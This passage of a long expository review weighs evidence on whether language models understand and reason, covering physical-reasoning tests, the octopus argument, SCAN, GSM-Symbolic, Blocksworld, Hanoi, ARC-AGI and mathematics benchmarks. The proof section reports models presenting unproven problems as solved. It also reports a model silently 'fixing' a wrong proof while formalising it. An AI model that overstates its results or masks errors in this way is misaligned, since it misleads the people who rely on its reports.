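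LeCun made a more ambitious claim with his best-known example. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but he believed no text in the world explained this, so a language model would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that GPT-4 handled such questions easily about a year after the prediction.

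LeCun's specific prediction therefore failed, though GPT-4's correct answer doesn't settle his larger point about text. The interview had put the question and its answer into writing, and GPT-4's training included images. A single correct answer also can't show whether a model has learned how objects move or only what to say about tables. A convincing test would need many new situations, chosen before anyone knew how the model would do.

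*MechReasoner* (2026) comes closer to this. It uses a simulator to build 1,120 questions about simple physical mechanisms, in six families, and grades them by complexity. GPT-5.5 answered 60.9% correctly, and OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 answered 32.2%. In every family, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 20 to 75 percentage points lower on the most complex questions than on the simplest. These results are more informative than a list of mistakes because they measure how performance changes with difficulty. On this evidence, newer models reason much better about physical situations, but not yet reliably when many parts interact.

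### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller's 2020 argument would apply even to a model that answered every question correctly. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between forms and what speakers want to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Because text contains only the forms, they conclude that a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

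In their story, an octopus that has been listening in on two people's messages cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. It manages small talk, and when the other person describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can pass by replying with a compliment. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" to anything outside the messages. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and its replies were useless.

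Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the practical prediction. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the octopus had heard only two people's conversations, while chatbots have been trained on a large part of everything written about bears. Philosophers and computer scientists have replied to the argument about meaning in different ways.

One reply is that text contains more than form. People usually write what they believe is true, so their statements carry information about which expressions mean the same thing. In 2021, William Merrill and colleagues proved that a system could work out these equivalences from enough statements if every expression in the language keeps the same meaning in all contexts. If meanings depend on context, as they do in human languages, the task can become impossible for any computer. The proof shows that Bender and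 Koller's conclusion is not true of every possible language, but it doesn't settle whether the conclusion is true of English.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) question the definition of meaning instead. They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a network can learn from text. Someone blind from birth can know a lot about colours this way. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023) accept that words must refer to things but doubt that each speaker needs contact with those things. A person who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still talk about Feynman, because they got the name through a chain of speakers going back to people who knew him. A language model's words come from human speakers too. A defender of the octopus argument could answer that a parrot's words also come from human speakers, yet few people think a parrot refers to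 anything.

The octopus argument also applies to fewer systems than it once did. Bender and Koller limited it to systems trained on form alone, and many current models also learn from images.

### The Turing test and Humanity's Last Exam

Levesque and colleagues disliked the Turing test because it rewards pretence and because a program can hide behind jokes and small talk, especially in a five-minute conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) kept the five-minute limit. Participants chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. Without the persona, they chose it 36% of the time.

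ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, fooled the judges 23% of the time. GPT-4o, which can answer vastly more questions, fooled them 21% of the time. These results suggest that the judges were responding to how well a system imitated a stranger in a short chat. A more knowledgeable system can do worse on this test if it sounds like an assistant. Still, a machine that answered at random or lost track of the conversation would be very unlikely to have won 73% of the time, and no system in 2018 could have kept up such a conversation.

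*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) instead tests knowledge, using 2,500 difficult questions from experts in many fields. It was a response to leading models scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic subjects. Scores rose from 13.4% on the text questions in early 2025 to 61.4% in September 2026.

The early scores were low partly by design. The makers tried candidate questions on the leading models of the day and rejected those the models could answer, much as Marcus and Davis had dropped the prompts that AI Dungeon handled well. The models therefore scored lower than they would have on a random sample of expert questions. The later rise in scores is harder to dismiss, because the test was built from questions that earlier models had failed, though some later models may have been trained on the published questions. Some of the official answers are also wrong. In 2025 the research organisation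 FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the answers to the text-only biology and chemistry questions conflicted with published research, so even an expert who answered every question correctly would not score 100%.

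## Controlled experiments with altered and unfamiliar problems

A high score on a fixed test doesn't show how a system got its answers. To investigate this, researchers have audited tests for shortcuts and also altered the problems. They keep a problem's logic but change details such as the names, the numbers or the length of the solution. Someone who understands the problem should do about as well as before, while a system that only recognises familiar types of problem should do worse.

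Marcus's 1997 experiment with binary numbers had this design. A drop in accuracy is evidence of missing understanding only if the altered problem is as clear as the original and no harder for someone who understands it. Most disputes about the experiments below concern whether those conditions held.

### New combinations of known commands

A person who learns an invented verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested networks for it using SCAN, a small language of 13 words that describe movements. "Jump left" means turn left, then jump. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump, then walk three times. SCAN has 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions.

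Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which were then the leading design for machine translation. They trained the networks on some of the commands and tested them on others, trying 180 configurations. The table gives the best result in each experiment.

| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on those needing up to 22 | 20.8% |
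| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The networks could handle commands they had never seen. One network reached about 93% accuracy after training on only 4% of the commands. But the networks failed almost completely on "jump twice", although they had learned "jump", "walk twice" and "run twice".

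The result for "turn left" helps explain why. Turning left is also part of the correct response to "walk left" and many other commands, so the networks had seen that action combined with others, whereas they had seen the jumping action only in response to "jump". In one network, the internal code for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", but the code for "jump" was not close to any other command's, so the network had apparently not grouped "jump" with the other verbs. The networks could learn the pattern, but they needed examples that a person would not. After training with 8 combined "jump" commands, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

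Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network shown "jump" only by itself may have too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) therefore tested new combinations of familiar words, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the follow-up found much more generalisation but still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules. Convolutional networks, a design borrowed from image recognition, did better on SCAN, though their remaining errors followed no clear pattern. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation.

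*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports that a redesigned recurrent network did substantially better than earlier ones. This is evidence against a limit in principle, but it supports the narrower view that the standard networks of 2017 needed either a new design or more examples. These networks were also small and trained only on SCAN, so the results are weak evidence about a language model that has read "jump" in many combinations.

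### School mathematics with new numbers and extra clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Apple researchers Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also made versions with extra steps or with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

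In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
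| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that language models do not reason formally but imitate the reasoning steps in their training data, though their abstract states this strongly. The two larger models in the table lost little accuracy when the names and numbers changed, and o1-preview also did well on problems with extra steps. The main evidence against the strongest models therefore comes from the problems with irrelevant clauses.

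For the smaller models, part of the drop on new numbers may be due to chance or arithmetic. GPT-4o's 95 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 89% to 98%. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* showed that scores varied no more between sets of 100 questions than chance would produce. It also found that some new numbers were larger than the originals. One problem involved 62 toys, while its template produced totals between 100 and 500. The post estimated that these larger numbers alone would lower the small model Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. The model's actual drop across all the templates was similar, at 5.9 points.

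In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) then retested 20 of the openly available models, treating the 50 versions of each problem as related rather than independent. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new problems contained larger numbers overall, and this difference explained half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect also disappeared under all four alternative prompt formats. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point.

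These objections don't explain the drop caused by irrelevant clauses, which for GPT-4o was 32 points, far too large to be chance. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, offers another explanation. Apple had not released those problems, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses, 945 of which were usable. With all of them included, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked which clauses were truly irrelevant and accepted only 117. One of the rejected clauses gave last month's sale price for an item, which a reader might reasonably use. On the problems with the 117 accepted clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero.

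GPT-4o was also in the 2024 study, so this suggests that much of its original drop came from unclear questions. But a language model decided which clauses were clear, and the clauses that one model rates as clear may be the ones that other models handle well. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for the first. The drop was negligible on that larger set too, but human judges would have been a better check.

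Ambiguous wording also doesn't explain every mistake in the original study. One problem lists the current prices of supplies a shopper is buying and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview reduced every price by 10% before adding them up, though the question asked what the shopper should pay now. The 2024 models did make mistakes that a careful schoolchild would avoid, but the headline figures probably overstate how often they did so.

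### Blocksworld in disguise

Planning researchers have long used a simple problem called Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to build a required stack. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes it in a test for language models. The prompt lists the actions and their rules, gives a starting arrangement and a goal, and asks for a plan. A program checks whether each action is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal.

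They also made a "Mystery" version, with the same rules but misleading names, to separate planning from familiarity with blocks. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking it "overcome" and unstacking it "feast". A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". The rule that a block can be picked up from the table only if it is clear, on the table and the hand is empty becomes a rule that an attack requires province, planet and harmony.

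| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Red is on blue, and yellow is on orange. Blue and orange are on the table. Red and yellow are clear. The hand is empty. | Object a craves object b, and object d craves object c. Planet b, planet c, province a, province d, harmony. |
| Goal | Orange is on red. | Object c craves object a. |
| Shortest plan | Unstack yellow from orange. Put down yellow. Pick up orange. Stack orange on red. | Feast d from c. Succumb d. Attack c. Overcome c from a. |

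GPT-4 solved the ordinary version of this problem, though it needlessly took red off blue first. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it on 600 problems with three to five blocks, none needing more than 16 steps. GPT-4 solved only 34.3% of them after seeing one worked example, and only 4.3% of the Mystery versions. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that training models specifically on Blocksworld had also helped little.

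Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 what each disguised term in Mystery Blocksworld meant, which tested part of a possible objection that the puzzle is unfair because people would find it harder too. GPT-4 could then have translated the problem, solved the ordinary version and translated the answer back, but its accuracy rose only to 10%. This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording for much of its success.

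OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better, solving 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. The Mystery wording had been public since 2022, so it could have been in the training data. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore replaced the names with random strings, and o1-preview still solved 37.3%, where earlier models had scored zero. It did much worse on longer problems, solving 23.6% of 110 ordinary problems with up to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans took 20 to 40 steps. When the researchers made goals impossible, it identified only 27% of the problems as unsolvable and wrote a full, invalid plan for 54%.

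Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in the main set in about a quarter of a second each. Classical planners are programs that search for a sequence of actions using a formal description of the rules. They don't learn from text, so changing the names doesn't affect them. The o1-preview model took about 40 seconds per ordinary problem and cost $42 per hundred.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created a much harder test with 360 new tasks in eight domains, including warehouse puzzles, lift control and deliveries. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and the classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

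| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 360 | 0 of 360 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore solved slightly more tasks than the best planner with ordinary names and about the same number with random ones. It was stronger in domains with repetitive action patterns and weaker in others. It solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making tasks, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 planetary rover tasks, compared with 31.

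Gemini often recognised the original domain behind the random names in its written reasoning, for instance by identifying a puzzle's structure as that of the game Sokoban. Memory of similar puzzles may have helped in those cases. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with random names than with ordinary ones, so recognition cannot explain most of its success.

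The original PlanBench problems have become easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four sets with a method based on PDDL, the formal input language of classical planners, but did much worse alone.

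### The case for an outside verifier

Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the PlanBench group at Arizona State University, has long argued that a language model should propose plans and something else should check them. In his "LLM-Modulo" design, a separate program tests each plan against the rules, and the model tries again if the plan fails. The user sees only plans that have passed. Valmeekam and colleagues report that such systems solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems before reasoning models existed.

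Kambhampati held this position partly because he thought ordinary language models mostly retrieve something close to text they have seen, which is not enough for planning. Another reason was that he and his co-authors already saw o1 as a different kind of system in 2024, which they described as an approximate reasoner. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are hard to reconcile with any general claim that language models cannot plan. A defender could still limit the claim to models that predate reasoning training.

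The other reason, that a model gives no guarantee that its plan is correct, still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues needed a separate program to identify the valid plans. They asked only for a plan that worked, not the shortest one, and say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans. The models also used far more computation than classical planners. For a delivery route with exact rules, a classical planner or an outside check is usually still the better choice. Problems whose rules nobody has written down are harder, because a verifier has nothing to check the plan against.

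### Longer versions of the same puzzle

Apple researchers returned to the subject in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, whose size could be increased in small steps. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. The rule for choosing each move stays the same, so adding disks makes the solution longer without requiring a new idea.

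The reasoning models solved small versions and then failed completely beyond some size. DeepSeek R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with 8 disks and none with 9. The Apple researchers also found, according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that ordinary language models often did better than reasoning models on the easiest versions, and that reasoning models wrote less once a puzzle was beyond them. The researchers took the results as evidence of a basic limit in how these models reason.

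Critics replied that some of the failures came from requiring the models to write out every move. If a move takes ten tokens, the solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, several times what the models could write in one answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, did very well at 15 disks when asked for a short program that prints the moves. These tests were preliminary, and the program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have remembered it without being able to work it out.

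Another reply concerned the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple test included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures.

Both objections are right about the largest puzzles, but the models had already failed on smaller ones. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 9 disks needs only about 5,000 tokens, so the output limit is unlikely to explain DeepSeek R1's failure on that puzzle. The models also failed on the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

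Failures on long solutions might also come from compounding error. The Apple researchers tested one version of this explanation by making DeepSeek R1 always choose its most likely next token, which removes errors caused by random sampling. The model then failed at 8 disks instead of 9. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but errors could still compound, because a model can make mistakes even when it always picks the most likely token.

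The *Comment* makes the more useful point that a longer solution is not necessarily harder to find. In the Tower of Hanoi, each move follows from a simple rule, while a shorter puzzle may require a search through many possible moves. A model can therefore write a hundred correct Hanoi moves and still fail a river crossing that takes 11. This weakens the Apple researchers' use of solution length to measure difficulty, but the river-crossing failure is still evidence that the models of early 2025 searched poorly.

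The evidence that survives shows that these models could describe a procedure and still fail to follow it over several hundred moves, but it doesn't show that this limit is permanent. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 later produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps, more than a 10-disk Hanoi solution requires. MAKER completed the 20-disk puzzle, though its designers supplied the strategy.

### Puzzles and games with unstated rules

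In all the experiments described so far, the problem states its rules or the training examples illustrate them at length. In 2019 Chollet introduced the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 to test whether a system could work out a new rule from very few examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that each puzzle shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The rules draw on basic ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so specialised knowledge gives little advantage.

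ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but makes the rules more complex. A puzzle may combine several rules, include a rule that changes with context, or use a symbol whose meaning the solver must infer from the examples. The puzzles are still static, so the solver sees all the information at the start.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to try actions, see what changes, infer how to win and then do it. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the games are meant to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes six games from an early preview, each with eight to ten levels. Every new level introduced something the player hadn't met. The ranking depended on how many levels a system completed, with the number of actions as a tiebreaker.

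The full version, released in March 2026, also measures efficiency, so its percentage score is not simply the share of levels a system finishes. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading AI model at launch, 0.50%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) said that, as far as the test's makers knew, it was the only general test of its kind at the time on which AI systems still had substantial room to improve.

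Scores then rose quickly. The foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. On 3 September, it reported scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its chosen action and manages its record of earlier turns.

A game can involve hundreds of actions, and the record grows with each one. If the harness drops the wrong part of the record, the model may repeat an experiment or lose a rule it had discovered. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which doesn't depend on any one company's features. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's context-management features.

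The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models, because it doesn't give one model the benefit of its maker's software. It is also better for measuring progress since March. The 99.9% figure shows how well the model can play when its maker's software manages the record. This may matter more to someone choosing a system for long tasks, provided that the same features help outside the test.

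The same network played in both cases, so the 37-point gap shows that the lower score was not the most it could achieve. But the network and the software achieved the higher score together, so someone who doubts that a network can manage its own memory could point out that the software did part of the job.

The results are strong evidence against Chollet's 2017 view that deep learning could not plan, at least for systems like these. They are weaker evidence about the world outside games, since each game has fixed rules and a clear way to win. It is also uncertain how unfamiliar the games were to GPT-6 Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers' training data had come to target earlier versions of the test. The foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for these scores, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them, but a company could still train one on many similar games.

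## Mathematics examinations, competitions and new proofs

The prediction that bigger models would not master mathematics came from the paper that introduced the MATH benchmark. One of the benchmark's problems asks how many different pairs can be chosen from six marbles, of which three are yellow and look the same, and the others are red, green and blue. The answer is seven, made up of one yellow pair and six pairs of different colours. A program checks only the final answer against the official one. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave six university students 20 problems each, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed two through arithmetic slips.

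The models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, but some results suggested that size was not the main obstacle. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and a few worked examples in its prompt, scored lower than a GPT-2 model less than a hundredth of its size that had been trained on mathematics exercises. A model with 0.1 billion parameters trained on those exercises also matched one 130 times larger trained without them. The models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering. The estimate of 10^35 parameters depended on the training text and the way of using the model staying the same, and both changed within fifteen months.

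### Minerva

In June 2022, Google researchers Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues described Minerva in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. Minerva was a version of Google's language model PaLM, trained further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The test prompt included four worked solutions, which led the model to write out its steps. In a second version of the test, Minerva attempted each problem many times and the researchers counted only its most common final answer.

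| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Voting helps even when most attempts fail. If a model gets a problem right in 34 attempts out of 100 and its wrong attempts are scattered over dozens of different answers, the right answer still gets the most votes.

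PaLM gained about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and Minerva gained nearly 11 when given a single attempt per problem. The 2021 estimate had used 1.3 points. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that progress would be slow if models only got larger, since PaLM still scored below 9% with 540 billion parameters. But they were wrong about what else was needed. Minerva, an ordinary Transformer trained to predict text, passed 50% with better training text, written working and a vote among its answers. One could call the vote a new algorithm, though a very simple one.

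Lewkowycz and colleagues also read some of Minerva's correct answers and found faulty reasoning behind a few of them, more often on harder problems. A test that marks only the final answer counts these as successes.

### Training on checkable answers

The next large gain came from reasoning models. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that o1 scored 94.8% on MATH, compared with 60.3% for GPT-4o. It said that reinforcement learning had produced the improvement but gave few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1*:

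1. Engineers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as a number or a piece of code that must pass tests.
2. A language model writes a group of different solutions to each problem, choosing its words partly at random.
3. The program gives a solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with a small extra reward for following the required format.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
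5. It makes every token in the above-average solutions slightly more likely and every token in the others slightly less likely, then moves on to new problems.

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is another case of the exploration problem, and earlier training on human text again makes it easier.

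DeepSeek tested an early version, R1-Zero, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training. Its solutions grew much longer, and it began to recheck its own steps, although nobody had shown it examples of checking. The training algorithm, a variant of the PPO algorithm that OpenAI had used for Dota 2, worked on solutions thousands of tokens long, which is further evidence against the belief that long horizons need a hierarchical method.

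The evidence is mixed on whether this method vindicates the call for new algorithms. It did not exist in this form in 2021, and it achieved far more than scale alone had. But its components were all available then, and Minerva had already passed the score that had been projected to require 10^35 parameters.

By 2025 MATH was too easy to separate the best models. Its questions and solutions had also been on the web for years, so part of the rise in scores may come from models having seen them in training. Researchers can test for this with altered school problems, such as those in GSM-Symbolic, or with new competitions, whose questions are unpublished until the day.

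### The Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems, set over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Most ask for a proof, and judges award up to seven points per problem.

Google DeepMind attempted the 2024 problems with two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof wrote formal proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. A neural network suggested the next step, Lean rejected it if it didn't follow, and a search program explored the promising branches. DeepMind trained the network by reinforcement learning on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean, rewarding it for finished proofs. During the competition, AlphaProof also generated variations of each problem and trained on those.

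Together the systems solved four of the six problems, all but the two in combinatorics, and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of these, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. However, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some of the proofs took up to three days.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limit. Both solved five problems and failed on the sixth. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its proofs. Both models were experimental and unavailable to the public, and the companies disclosed little about how much computation the models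 used.

### Right answers with bad proofs

A few months earlier, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) had reported very different results. Leading reasoning models attempted the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the competition, and expert judges marked their proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the points. Every other model got less than 5%, including some that did well on examinations with numerical answers.

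The models' proofs skipped steps as obvious or generalised from a few small cases without justification. Some gave a boxed final answer when the problem had asked for a proof, probably because of the models' training. The responses also presented the problems as solved. When the researchers used language models to mark the same proofs, the marks were up to 20 times too high.

This is the expected result of training that rewards only the final number, because a lucky guess earns as much as a sound argument. The result is good evidence that high scores on numerical tests exaggerated what those models could do, but weaker evidence of a lasting limit. On the 2025 International Olympiad, the same research group found that the best publicly available model, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 13 of 42 points, below the bronze threshold. The experimental systems got 35 on the same problems.

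One way to close the gap is to reward the argument itself. For DeepSeekMath-V2, described in November 2025, DeepSeek trained one network to find faults in proofs and another to write proofs that the first would accept. Using a great deal of computation per problem, the model reached gold level on the 2025 International Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition whose best human score that year was 90. Both sets of problems were already public, so these scores are less reliable than ones obtained during the competitions.

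Models have more room to improve on broader tests. *MathNet* (2026) collects 30,676 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries in 17 languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% and GPT-5 scored 69.3%.

### What each check establishes

For open research problems, nobody has an answer key. Four kinds of check are in use, and they establish different things.

| Check | What it establishes | What it can miss |
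|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The answer matches the key | Lucky guesses, faulty reasoning, errors in the key |
| Human marking | Experts followed the argument and found it sound | Subtle errors, especially in long proofs |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A formal statement that differs from the intended one, and errors in any accompanying text |
| Peer review | Independent specialists judge the result correct, new and worth publishing | Errors that the reviewers overlook |

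Lean checks logic the most strictly of these. A small trusted program checks every line, regardless of the proof's length or its author's reputation. But somebody still has to confirm that the formal theorem means what people think it means, and that the proof adds no extra axioms and contains no "sorry", Lean's word for a missing step.

A valid formal proof is also little evidence that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The written proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model instead returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that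 Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the written proof was correct.

None of the first three checks shows that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing papers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

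### Research problems with and without known answers

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the final-answer method to very hard problems written by professional mathematicians. The hardest group, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research, but every FrontierMath problem has one definite answer that a program can check. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems.

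In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the whole benchmark's problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set, and that Epoch considered the tier saturated. The errors cannot account for most of that rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty and the 2025 model had really solved all of them, its score would have been about 47%. A more serious concern is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, though Epoch withheld some.

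Results on unsolved problems have been much more uneven. When Epoch gave AI systems 68 open Erdős problems and a fixed budget, the systems solved two. Every FrontierMath problem has an answer that a specialist has already found and that is short enough to check, whereas an open problem may need a method that nobody has invented, or may be false as stated. The systems might also have solved more with a larger budget.

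### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* the pressure and *f* an outside force, they read

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

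The term Δ*u* represents viscosity, which smooths the motion, and the condition ∇·*u* = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, an event mathematicians call blowup.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that its system proved that blowup can happen. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its total energy remains finite. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, then wrote a more readable account in two parts, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) and *Part II* (2026). In outline, the construction goes as follows:

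1. It begins with a vortex that shrinks and spins faster as time *t* approaches 1. The vortex satisfies the equations except in a ring-shaped region around its core, where an unbalanced term grows without limit. Letting *f* absorb that term would make the force infinite, which the rules forbid.
2. Fast, small waves in the ring supply the missing balance. A wave's velocity averages to zero, but the product of two of its components need not, so waves can carry momentum from one place to another.
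3. The waves have to obey the equations too, at least approximately. The vortex first strengthens each wave and viscosity then damps it, which limits the directions in which it can carry momentum. The vortex therefore has to have a shape for which the required direction is available.
4. The waves leave smaller errors. Repeated corrections reduce these until what remains fades faster than any power of the vortex's size, and a smooth force can absorb it.

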